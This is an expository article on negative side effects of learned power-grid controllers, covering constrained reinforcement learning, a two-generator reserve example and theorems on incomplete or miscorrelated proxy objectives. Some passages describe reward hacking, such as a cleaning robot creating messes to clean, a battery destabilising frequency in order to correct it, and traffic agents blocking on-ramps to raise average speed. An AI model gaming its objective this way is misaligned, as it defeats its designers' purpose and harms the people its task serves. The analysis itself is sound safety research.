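# Negative side effects of learned control objectives that leave out safety-relevant behaviour

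## Learned controllers and the side effects of their objectives

A learned controller is a rule that turns measurements into control actions, with parameters that come from data or trial and error. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) covers controllers for dispatching power plants, holding voltage steady, charging electric vehicles, managing energy use in buildings and restoring a grid after an outage. In every case, training adjusts the parameters to raise or lower one quantity, the objective, such as operating cost or a performance score, within any constraints the designer has stated.

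A negative side effect is harm that a controller causes while pursuing its objective, because neither the objective nor the constraints mention that harm. In infrastructure, the worrying cases involve an omitted behaviour, which is one that safety requires but the learning problem leaves out, such as staying stable when the grid's characteristics change or keeping spare capacity in case a generator fails. A controller can lose such a behaviour during training without any drop in its score, so the people who trained it may not notice.

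### A battery that responds to frequency

A large battery can connect to the grid through an inverter, which converts the battery's direct current into alternating current. The inverter measures the grid's frequency many times a second, and a control rule sets how much power the battery injects or absorbs.

Frequency is the number of cycles per second of the alternating current, nominally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. It depends on how fast the large generators turn. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down and frequency falls, and when there is a surplus, it rises. Keeping frequency near its nominal value therefore means balancing supply and demand from second to second.

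How fast the frequency moves after an upset depends on inertia, the grid's resistance to sudden change, which comes mainly from the mass of those rotating generators. Engineers express it as a constant $H$ in seconds, the time for which the stored energy of rotation could supply the system's rated power. To a good approximation,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0}{2H}\,\Delta P$$

where $f_0$ is the nominal frequency and $\Delta P$ is the imbalance as a fraction of rated power. If a 50 Hz grid suddenly loses 5% of its supply, the frequency starts to fall at 0.25 Hz per second when $H$ is 5 seconds, and at 0.625 Hz per second when $H$ is 2. Solar panels and batteries have no rotating mass to contribute, and the electronics of most modern wind turbines decouple theirs from the grid. As Hidalgo-Gonzalez (2020), in *Learning and Control Systems for the Integration of Renewable Energy*, points out,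 inertia falls as such sources take a larger share, and it also begins to vary with time. An inverter can make up for some of the missing mass with virtual inertia, a control action proportional to the rate of change of frequency.

A conventional rule for the battery might be $u = -k\,\Delta f - m\,\frac{df}{dt}$, where $u$ is the power injected, $\Delta f$ is the deviation from nominal frequency, and an engineer picks $k$ and $m$. A learned controller can keep this form and fit $k$ and $m$ to data, or it can replace the right-hand side with a neural network. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Energy Systems*, the abstract of a talk, says that learned controllers are attractive because inverters can carry out complicated control functions very quickly, but that stability and safety are hard to enforce on a trained controller.

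Voltage is the electrical pressure at a point in the network, which engineers call a bus. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage differs from bus to bus, and equipment can trip or suffer damage if the voltage leaves a set band. A contingency is the sudden loss of a line, generator or other component. A grid has N-1 security, as Hagmar et al. (2023) use the term, if it can withstand the loss of any single component. Reserve is generating or storage capacity that the operator leaves unused so that it is available after a contingency. Because reserve costs money and brings no visible benefit on a normal day, an optimiser may remove it as waste.

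According to *Structured Control and Learning for Sustainable Power Systems*, lower inertia and greater uncertainty have already reduced the grid's safety margins. This leaves less room for mistakes by learned controllers.

### The learning problem, written out

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For the battery, the state $s_t$ is the condition of the system at time $t$, including the frequency, its rate of change and the charge left in the battery. The action $a_t$ is the power the battery injects. The policy $\pi$ is the control rule that maps states to actions. The reward $r$ is a number that scores each step, for instance a penalty that grows with the deviation from 50 Hz. A constraint is a condition that the controller must meet regardless of the reward.

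The usual way to combine these is the constrained Markov decision process, a framework that *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Altman's work of 1999. The next state depends, with some randomness, only on the present state and action. The designer supplies a reward $r$, one or more costs $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and a limit $d_i$ for each cost. Training then looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \quad \text{for each } i.$$

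Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over possible outcomes under the policy, and $\gamma \le 1$ sets how much later steps count. By convention, the reward measures task performance and the costs measure safety.

Both expressions are averages, so the constraint is weaker than a newcomer might expect. Suppose the controller acts every five minutes, 288 times a day, and each step outside the voltage limits incurs a cost of 1. With $\gamma = 1$, a daily cost limit of 2.88 permits violations in 1% of steps on average. A controller that strays for a few minutes most days can satisfy this constraint, and so can one that stays within the voltage limits for 99 days and spends the whole of the hundredth outside them. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the general point that the formulation gives only statistical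 guarantees and does not prohibit individual violations. Setting the cost limit to zero rules out violations in theory, provided the costs are never negative, but the constraint may then be hard to satisfy in training.

Looser formulations of safety limits are still common. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) starts from strict voltage limits at every energised bus and phase, but then writes them as a cap on expected cumulative cost, which can allow individual violations that the original limits forbid.

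Worked examples show most clearly what designers put into $r$ and $c_i$. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of five grid-operation tasks, each a constrained Markov decision process.

| Task in the benchmark of Pan and colleagues | Reward | Safety costs |
|---|---|---|
| Five generating companies bid into a wholesale market | Each company's profit | Line overloads |
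| A transmission operator switches on and dispatches 54 generators | Low operating cost | Line overloads; reserve shortfalls |
| A distribution operator curtails or shifts six flexible loads | Low network losses | Voltage violations |
| Twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads cooperate | Low network losses | Voltage, thermal and device-feasibility violations |
| A data centre schedules its computing, cooling and local power | Low energy use, cost and emissions | Power imbalance; overheated servers; unfinished work |

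The safety costs differ across the five tasks. Only one task has a separate cost for reserve. Thermal overload counts as a safety cost for the twelve cooperating devices but not for the distribution operator, although both tasks concern distribution networks. None of the tasks has a cost for frequency instability, and the transmission task could hardly have one, because it advances in half-hour steps and does not simulate the seconds after a generator trips.

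A scheduling benchmark can reasonably leave frequency regulation to faster controllers, but anyone who deploys a policy trained on it has to know what the designers left for others to handle.

### What counts as a side effect

The term "negative side effects" reached grid control from research on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but a room holds many other things the robot could damage, and it may be impossible to list them all.

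"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. An agent that optimises it may then cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. The paper attributes this problem to the objective itself, so the harm would follow even with perfect learning and infinite data. It also argues that such disruptions are likely to be bad on average, because the existing state of the environment tends to reflect what people want. This is quite convincing for a power grid, where engineers have set the margins deliberately and a large unplanned change to them is rarely an improvement, though it can seem optimistic for the world at large.

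Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, put more weight on what is missing from the system's model. They define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur alongside the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world. Their standard example is a self-driving car that its developers have carefully tested for pedestrians and traffic rules, but that drives through a puddle at speed and soaks people on the pavement. This is optimal for a car that minimises travel time, and its model does not include splashing pedestrians.

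On this account, the objective isn't always at fault. Self-driving cars in Boston, for example, stopped for seagulls that would not move. The users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars had no way to predict that edging forward would scare the birds away.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, randomness, observability, and whether they stop the system from finishing its task. Side effects on a power grid are often difficult cases under this classification. They observe that a side effect is hard to identify at design time if it leaves the assigned task intact. A battery, for example, may regulate frequency well for months before conditions arrive in which its control rule makes the network oscillate. The mitigation methods in their survey mostly target harms that are significant but not safety-critical. For safety-critical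 harms, they expect the model to be redesigned and the system to be evaluated extensively before it returns to service, so this literature may not offer a ready-made fix for a power grid.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe, whether the change is good or bad. The definition does not depend on what anyone intended or foresaw.

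This section's definition takes the harm from Saisubramanian and colleagues and the test of explicit mention from Klassen and colleagues. It also uses the word "causes", which needs some care when applied to a grid. Suppose a learned scheduler runs the cheapest plants so tightly that no reserve remains, and a storm then takes out a generator and a city loses power. The scheduler caused the lack of anything to replace the generator, though it did not cause the storm. To establish this, an investigator has to compare the blackout with what would have happened under a different scheduler. *Negative side effects*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, describes estimating how the world would have gone if the system had been absent or had acted differently as a recurring theme in attempts to measure side effects. *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using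 Causal Graphs* (Ashton, 2022) holds more strictly that one can speak of an algorithm's side effect only after establishing its purpose and mapping the relevant causal mechanisms. This mapping is at least feasible for a grid, because its physics is well understood.

### Failures that look similar

Several other things can go wrong with a learned controller, and each calls for a different repair. The battery can illustrate all of them.

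Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as what happens when the formal objective has an easy solution that scores well but defeats the designer's purpose. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up messes makes messes to clean. A battery rewarded for every frequency deviation it corrects could similarly push the frequency off and then pull it back. In these cases the task itself fails, whereas with a side effect the battery keeps the frequency near 50 Hz but causes damage elsewhere. Fixing a hacked reward requires a better measure of the task, but that would not supply a missing requirement about something else.

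Unsafe exploration is harm that a controller causes while it is learning. The controller must try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on a live grid one bad trial could trip a line. Designers of simple systems often hard-code a few prohibitions, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that this would work for an agent running a power grid, which could fail in a large number of ways. Training in a simulator removes most of this danger but not the side effects, because the controller still learns to optimise the same incomplete objective.

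Distributional shift means that conditions in use differ from conditions in training. Amodei and colleagues again use a power grid as an example. An agent might wrongly but confidently perceive that a region lacks power, send more, and overload the network. This could happen even with a flawless objective, because the error is in the agent's beliefs. More varied training data or reliable estimates of its own uncertainty would help.

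A controller can also violate a constraint that the designer did state. For example, it may break a specified voltage limit because training did not converge, the simulator was inaccurate, or the limit held only on average. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning deals with this problem. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes the overarching goal of the field as training policies that satisfy safety constraints while maximising rewards. On that description, the list of constraints is an input, so a method can fully reach the goal and still produce a controller with severe side effects if the list is incomplete.

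### Three hard cases

A voltage controller can keep every bus within limits and still wear out the switching equipment. Many transformers adjust voltage with a tap changer, a mechanical switch whose contacts wear a little each time it moves. If the reward penalises voltage deviation but nothing penalises switching, a controller that decides every five minutes can move the switch up to 288 times a day for negligible improvements. This fits the definition of a negative side effect because the task succeeds, no stated constraint is broken, and the controller's own actions cause the harm. It is less clear whether the omitted requirement concerns safety or only maintenance costs. It probably concerns both, since the early failure of a tap changer is itself a contingency and affects the equipment that holds the voltage.

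It is harder to say whether a harm is a side effect when the designer knew about it and accepted it. In a hypothetical variant of the demand-response task, the controller curtails flexible loads to reduce network losses. More power is lost on the way to the far end of a feeder, so the best policy for this objective may be to curtail the same few customers there repeatedly. The designer notices this and deploys the controller anyway.

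Whether a harm the designer knew about counts as a side effect depends on the definition. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, defines a side effect as an unintended consequence of an agent's action, and it is at least odd to call a harm unintended when the designer saw it happen and carried on. In medicine, from which Ashton takes the comparison, the term includes known effects, which are listed on a drug's leaflet. Saisubramanian and colleagues likewise allow that users may learn of an unavoidable side effect and accept the system as it is.

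Whether the repeated curtailment is a side effect depends on whether the objective or constraints include it. If the designer left it out, it is a side effect, even if the designer was fully aware of it. If the designer included it with a small penalty and the controller incurred that penalty, it is a trade-off the designer chose. This definition describes how the harm arose and does not excuse anyone. Ashton warns that the label "side effect" tacitly lowers responsibility for the harm. The warning applies most strongly when the designer knew about the curtailment and left it out, since "side effect" is then technically correct but "accident" would be false.

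The last case is a controller that fails only in conditions that were rare in training. The sources disagree on whether this is a negative side effect. Amodei and colleagues classify it as distributional shift, a separate problem with a separate cause. Saisubramanian and colleagues count distributional shift among the causes of negative side effects, so their category includes this case.

A thought experiment can help distinguish failures caused by too little data from those caused by the objective. It involves retraining the controller with the rare condition made common in the training data and the objective and constraints unchanged. Suppose the battery's controller had seen few hours of low inertia, and its reward penalises frequency deviation. If the retrained controller handles low inertia, the original failure came from too few examples. If it still fails because the reward covers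 only the first two seconds after a disturbance and the oscillation builds up later, the objective was incomplete, and more data would not have fixed it.

The distinction between a flawed objective and inadequate training data blurs when a harm arises only in rare conditions. The objective is an average, so a condition that makes up one ten-thousandth of training carries roughly one ten-thousandth of the weight. An objective that includes a harm in principle can therefore give it almost no weight in practice. Reserve, for example, matters only when something breaks. If such failures are that rare in the training data, the problem lies partly in the objective and partly in the data, and a designer would be wise to check both.

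### A gap in the problem statement

Once a designer identifies a side effect and writes it into the objective, it is no longer a side effect. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues make this criticism of methods that mark off forbidden areas or add side effects as a secondary objective. They write that side effects in such methods "just become part of the specification", which departs from the term's original meaning.

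In the benchmark of Pan and colleagues, a controller that overloads a distribution line violates a stated safety cost in the task with twelve cooperating devices. In the distribution operator's task, the same overload would be a side effect, although the two events are physically identical. Whether an event is a side effect therefore depends on what the controller does, what people need from it, and whether the designer's problem statement covers that need.

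Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects are worth studying as a general problem, because designers omit similar things across tasks and the cause of those omissions deserves study in its own right. They concede that one could instead treat side effects as peculiar to each task and leave each designer to deal with them. Some readers will go further and conclude that the term is empty and that the only real advice is to write better objectives. Grid control supports the claim that omissions are similar across tasks, since stability, voltage limits, reserve and N-1 security matter to nearly every grid controller. Power engineers wrote these requirements down long before anybody trained a neural network. In this respect grid control is easier than the vase example, because existing manuals already contain much of what the learning problem omits.

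Klassen and colleagues list six situations that lead people to underspecify a goal. Their list concerns symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of steps towards a goal, but it also applies well to learned controllers. The designer may not realise that the harm can happen. The designer may misunderstand what a variable in the model stands for, or may not know that the model has a variable that could express the requirement. The model may lack such a variable, as with frequency in a simulator that moves in half-hour steps. The model may wrongly show the harm to be impossible. Finally, a user without training may expect the machine to infer obvious requirements, as a human colleague would.

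Model errors deserve particular attention in power grids because, as Hidalgo-Gonzalez notes, models of power dynamics have treated inertia as fixed. A controller that is stable in such a model can be unstable on a real grid with a different inertia. Klassen and colleagues observe that a more complete goal may not help in situations like this, since a plan that satisfies the goal in the model can still cause the harm in reality. A designer could add a stability constraint and test it in the fixed-inertia simulator without detecting the problem. The problem statement therefore has to include the model and the range of conditions it covers, along with the objective and the constraints.

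To measure side effects, an experimenter must leave the penalty for damage out of training and score the damage afterwards. If training penalises the controller for breaking vases, the experiment measures how well it responds to that penalty. SafeLife, a simulated world that Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues single out for its richness, allows the experimenter to withhold the penalty. The agent must build patterns of living cells in marked positions, and the hard version of the task includes no signal that other cells should stay undisturbed. A grid researcher could do the same with Pan and colleagues' transmission task by training a policy on operating cost alone and then counting reserve shortfalls.

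### The vocabulary in power engineering, and an objection to it

Research on side effects moved from household examples such as vases to power systems around December 2020, when *Electric Power Systems Research* published *Learning to control in power systems* (Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez et al., 2020). *Learning to control in power systems* builds on the classifications of AI safety research and focuses on four safety problems that arise when grid operations rely on learning for control. Two case studies, one in frequency regulation and one in distribution system control, illustrate the problems and show measures against them. The paper also gives general guidelines for engineers who want to make safety risks a central part of design.

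The article contributes a way of framing these failures. Its case studies were chosen to illustrate a set of problems, so they can show that the categories fit grid control, but not how often such failures occur. Frequency regulation was still an apt choice. Hidalgo-Gonzalez's dissertation of the same year includes a learned frequency controller to which she added virtual inertia to guarantee stability when renewable sources dominate and inertia is low.

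Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticise this vocabulary in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They compare three of Amodei and colleagues' categories with real incidents and conclude that the categories describe part of what went wrong but miss the social and organisational setting.

The most detailed cases are two crashes, classed as unsafe exploration, in which people did not use an available safety mechanism. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at a phone. Journalists focused on the software's failure to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board instead stressed that Uber's managers could review their operators' behaviour but rarely did, and it blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida. The driver could override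 the system at any time, but investigators found over-reliance on the automation and a poor understanding of its limits.

Raji and Dobbe raise two objections to the idea of side effects. First, they argue that the term presumes a well-meaning designer who overlooked something, when companies sometimes knowingly choose a harm because it falls on people with less power. They cite the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's recommendations, which led to a class action over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. Second, they argue that a system can do harm before it takes any action, because training consumes energy and poorly paid workers label the data. Dobbe later made a similar argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which objects to framing foreseeable malfunctions as a cause of "unintended harms" and holds that safety can only be designed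 into whole systems, not into AI models alone.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to a grid, because the incidents come from cars, film recommendations and medicine. Raji and Dobbe also picked them to fit the categories under discussion, so they cannot show what share of failures has organisational roots. Part of the objection is also weaker against a definition that doesn't mention intention. A harm that the designer knew about and left out is still a side effect, and the customers at the end of the feeder have the same reason to complain whether or not the designer knew. The definition covers only what the controller does in operation, not the harm done in building it, so anyone assessing the total harm of an AI system would need a broader term.

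The objection is strongest on the question of who supplies what the objective leaves out. A good safety culture gets the controller tested at low inertia before it reaches the grid, and consultation gets the complaints of customers at the far end of the feeder onto the list of requirements. Neither changes the controller's poles (the numbers that determine whether its oscillations die out or grow), so neither can make an unstable controller stable. Operators could also rely too heavily on a learned scheduler. If they assume that it keeps reserve because the human schedulers before it always did, they will not think to check.

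## Why optimisation erodes what the objective leaves out

An optimiser cuts reserve for an economic reason that applies to many other safe behaviours. Safe behaviour usually uses up a resource, such as fuel, generating capacity, battery charge or time, and the controller can raise its score by using that resource for something the objective rewards. Training reinforces changes that raise the score, so with enough training the controller moves the resource to that other use. The safe behaviour then shrinks until something other than the objective stops the decline.

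An objective can erode safe behaviour without rewarding danger, if it penalises the use of resources that safe behaviour needs and gives no credit for safety. But if a safe behaviour doesn't lower the score, training creates no pressure to remove it or to keep it. A controller with little training may also never learn to give up safety for a better score, and a safety device outside its control may limit the damage.

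### Unwritten margins

Optimisation also tends to push a system up against the limits that the designer did write down. If a scheduler could save money by adjusting its generators slightly without breaking a constraint, its schedule would not be the cheapest. At the cheapest schedule, every adjustment that would save money would break a constraint, so the schedule lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow.

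Reinforcement learning has the same geometry. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. Its average reward, $\sum \mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, is linear in $\mu$. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each cost limit in a constrained Markov decision process removes part of it. A linear function on a polytope always has a maximum at a corner. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) credits Karwowski and colleagues with using this geometry to explain why a flawed objective can work for a while. The best policies for the flawed and true objectives diverge once optimisation reaches a face where the two rewards conflict.

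Optimisation uses up margins that nobody wrote down. Suppose a line can carry 100 MW, but operators rarely loaded it above 80 MW because they did not trust the forecasts. If the cheapest power station is at the far end, a cost-minimising controller with a stated limit of 100 MW will load the line to 100 MW whenever demand is high enough. The 20 MW margin is lost because it existed only in the operators' habits. If a controller is allowed some violations and each one saves money, it will also use the whole allowance.

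Some objectives preserve a margin by accident. If the reward penalises the squared deviation from nominal voltage, the best voltage is in the middle of the permitted band, well away from both limits. Optimisation then favours heavier use of the equipment that holds the voltage there, such as the tap changer.

### Two generators and one missing requirement

A small grid has a demand of 100 MW and two generators. Generator A costs 20 per MWh and generator B costs 50. Both are online with no minimum output. Each can supply up to 100 MW and can raise its output by 50 MW in ten minutes.

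If the objective includes only cost, A supplies all the demand and B idles at zero output, at a cost of 2,000 per hour. If A then fails, B can reach only 50 MW within ten minutes, which leaves the other 50 MW of demand unmet.

Now suppose the grid must be able to cover the loss of either unit within ten minutes. If A fails, B's existing output plus 50 must reach 100, so B must already be producing at least 50. Likewise, A must be producing at least 50 in case B fails. The only schedule that meets both conditions has each unit producing exactly 50.

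| Schedule | A (MW) | B (MW) | Cost per hour | Shortfall if A fails (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Halfway | 75 | 25 | 2,750 | 25 |
| Cover for either loss | 50 | 50 | 3,500 | 0 |

Dropping the unstated requirement saves 1,500 per hour. If B produces $b$ megawatts, with $b$ between 0 and 50, the cost is $2000 + 30b$ and the shortfall after losing A is $50 - b$. Each megawatt moved from B to A therefore saves 30 per hour and adds one megawatt to the shortfall. Because the saving is the same for every megawatt, nothing in the cost signal stops training partway, and a penalty on the shortfall would change the result only if it were at least 30 per megawatt per hour.

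Both schedules meet demand exactly and stay within every generator limit. Until A fails, their operating records differ only in the generators' outputs and the cost, which is lower for the dangerous schedule.

The requirement also adds no cost when demand is low. At 50 MW, the cheapest schedule runs A at 50 MW and B at zero, and B can replace A within ten minutes. Cover costs money only when demand rises above 50 MW. Someone who tested the cost-minimising controller only overnight would therefore conclude that it was secure, but it would lack cover the following afternoon, when demand is higher.

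Even the secure schedule's ten-minute requirement does not cover the first few seconds after a loss of generation. A 50 MW loss is half the remaining generator's rated power. With an inertia constant of 5 seconds, the frequency of a 50 Hz grid would start to fall at 2.5 Hz per second, ten times as fast as in the earlier example with a 5% loss. A grid this small would probably need to disconnect customers or draw on a battery long before the ten minutes were up.

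### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this argument. It describes the world by $L$ attributes $s_1, \dots, s_L$. A person's true utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$.

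The person gives the agent a proxy objective in place of the true one. The proxy depends on fewer than $L$ attributes and strictly increases with each of them. The agent moves the world continuously through feasible states so that the proxy approaches its highest achievable value, or grows without limit if it has no upper bound.

The two generators fit this model. Let $s_1$ be the hourly saving compared with the secure schedule, and let $s_2$ be cover, defined as the negative of the shortfall after losing A. The resource limit is $s_1 + 30 s_2 \le 0$, the floor on cover is $-50$, and the proxy is $s_1$ alone.

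Their first result is that if the agent settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. The proof is an exchange argument. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the limited resource this frees to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the agent would not have finished. In the example, cover ends at $-50$ and the saving at 1,500.

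Reaching the floor need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, because the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the exact conditions under which optimisation drives true utility below any level $u$ one cares to name. It has two parts:

- For every $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ must be compact, which means that it contains its own edges and does not run off to infinity.
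- At least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor, and how low depends on $u$.

Compactness is necessary and sufficient for such a floor to exist for every $u$, every incomplete proxy and every unmentioned attribute. It is sufficient because the feasible states worth at least $u$ then form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering an unmentioned attribute from that state and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one gives a new state with a higher proxy score than any state worth $u$ or more. An agent that optimises fully must therefore end up in a state worth less than $u$. The floor matters because it must leave room to lower the unmentioned attribute.

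Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} / \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$, roughly the utility gained by putting one more unit of resource into it. Compactness holds if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, $\partial C/\partial s_i$ stays above some positive number, and each sensitivity falls towards zero without ever rising as its attribute grows. The condition requires the gains from the mentioned attributes to shrink while the losses from the neglected ones do not.

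### How well the conditions fit a power grid

The assumption that more of every attribute is better fits a power grid poorly. Voltage can be too high as well as too low, so the attribute would have to be something like the distance to the nearest limit. Reserve beyond what is needed to cover the largest likely loss is worth little. An optimiser that removes this surplus does no noticeable harm, and some of what learned controllers remove is probably surplus.

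The exchange argument also holds only if every cut in an unmentioned attribute frees something useful. With the two generators, this condition fails when demand is at or below 50 MW, because running B would cost more and improve nothing. Real grids have similar periods when the cheapest schedule happens to be safe.

The condition on floors limits the theorem most, because physical quantities have limits. A battery cannot hold less than zero charge, and a generator cannot fall short by more than it was supplying. Utility can then fall only as low as the floor allows. An example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows how mild the loss can be. A recommender system has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being). Utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If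 no attribute can go below zero and the proxy is the sum of any two, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others. Utility is then about 14.1, roughly 30% below the best.

However, a lower limit in megawatts does not set the same lower limit on harm. In the two-generator example, the shortfall after losing A is 50 MW. If nothing disconnects customers in time, B may trip under the whole load, and all 100 MW are lost.

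The usual safeguard against this is protection equipment. Relays disconnect an overloaded line before it is damaged, and other devices cut off some customers when frequency falls too far. These measures limit the damage, but they save the equipment by sacrificing some people's supply. Engineers also chose the protection settings for a grid that human operators ran with margins. A controller that holds lines at their limits for hours will trigger protection more often, and each disconnected line shifts its flow onto neighbouring lines that may also be at their limits.

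The assumption of full optimisation often fails for neural networks. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not satisfy even the learning objective its designers gave it. But for a problem as small as the two-generator one, an ordinary solver finds the exact optimum immediately.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth finds the theorem insightful but objects that it covers only proxies that omit an attribute entirely, when a proxy could instead include everything in simplified form. Cross and colleagues analyse proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They assume that the attributes have finite limits, which suits a grid better than the original model does.

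Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Some proxy that includes every attribute will drive true utility down to a level $\eta$ or below if and only if some point on the frontier has a utility that low. With the two generators, every schedule from $b=0$ to $b=50$ is on the frontier, so an objective that includes cover but gives it too little weight still ends at a 50 MW shortfall. A grid designer therefore cannot always protect a requirement just by including it in the objective. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

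### Freezing the rest, or updating the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy is the true utility function with those attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Starting from the secure schedule, an agent under this rule could save nothing on the two generators, because the whole saving came from reducing cover. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Impact penalties are meant to approximate this rule by discouraging change in general.

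The other remedy is for a person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This does not protect against an agent that wastes resources, since it could do great damage before the first update, and the safest course would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only when this raises the proxy. The person builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Near the starting state, any gain in this proxy is a gain in true utility. The person must update the proxy before the agent leaves that neighbourhood, so the agent must not change the world faster than people can react.

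Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the proxy always consists of the most and the least sensitive attributes, and all others are frozen, the process converges to the best achievable state. The proof requires diminishing returns in $U$ and a convex resource limit.

In this model the person sees every attribute and knows how much each one matters. An operator who has forgotten about reserve does neither, and will see nothing wrong until a generator fails. Updating the objective could work for hourly schedules if someone calculates the reserve shortfall each time, but it would be too slow for a battery whose control rule makes the frequency oscillate within seconds.

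### When the proxy correlates with what it omits

Optimising an objective can preserve behaviour that the objective leaves out. If the cheapest power plants can also increase output fastest, a scheduler that runs several of them at part load may keep plenty of reserve by accident. Designers also choose proxies because they seem to correlate with what people want, so one might hope the correlation is strong enough to preserve the omitted behaviour.

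Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied when this hope fails in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, which for a grid could be how operators run it today. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as any case where a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is broader than Amodei and colleagues' usage and includes many negative side effects.

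In one traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic made up mostly of human drivers. In ordinary driving, journeys take less time when average speed is higher. But autonomous cars trained to raise average speed block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely while drivers on the ramps are stuck.

The other simulators include one of a pandemic, where the policy sets restrictions, and one of patients with diabetes, where it gives insulin. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone broke the correlation. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with values closer to zero being better.

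| Simulator in the study of Laidlaw and colleagues | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with occupancy penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Speed stands in for journey time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | Puts cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

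The occupancy penalty, which improved on the base policy in all three, discourages the learned policy from spending its time in states and actions that the base policy rarely visits. It comes from a theorem. For a learned policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

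Here $J$ is the average reward, $R$ is the true reward, $\tilde R$ is the proxy, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how far the occupancy measures of the two policies differ. Suppose $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 0.36$, and the proxy improves by half a standard deviation. The theorem then guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 0.175 standard deviations. If the proxy had improved by less than 0.36 standard deviations, the theorem would guarantee no improvement in the true reward.

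Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalising differences between individual actions, which is easier, but this failed to improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin simulators. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a battery controller that injected a little too much power at every step would run the battery flat.

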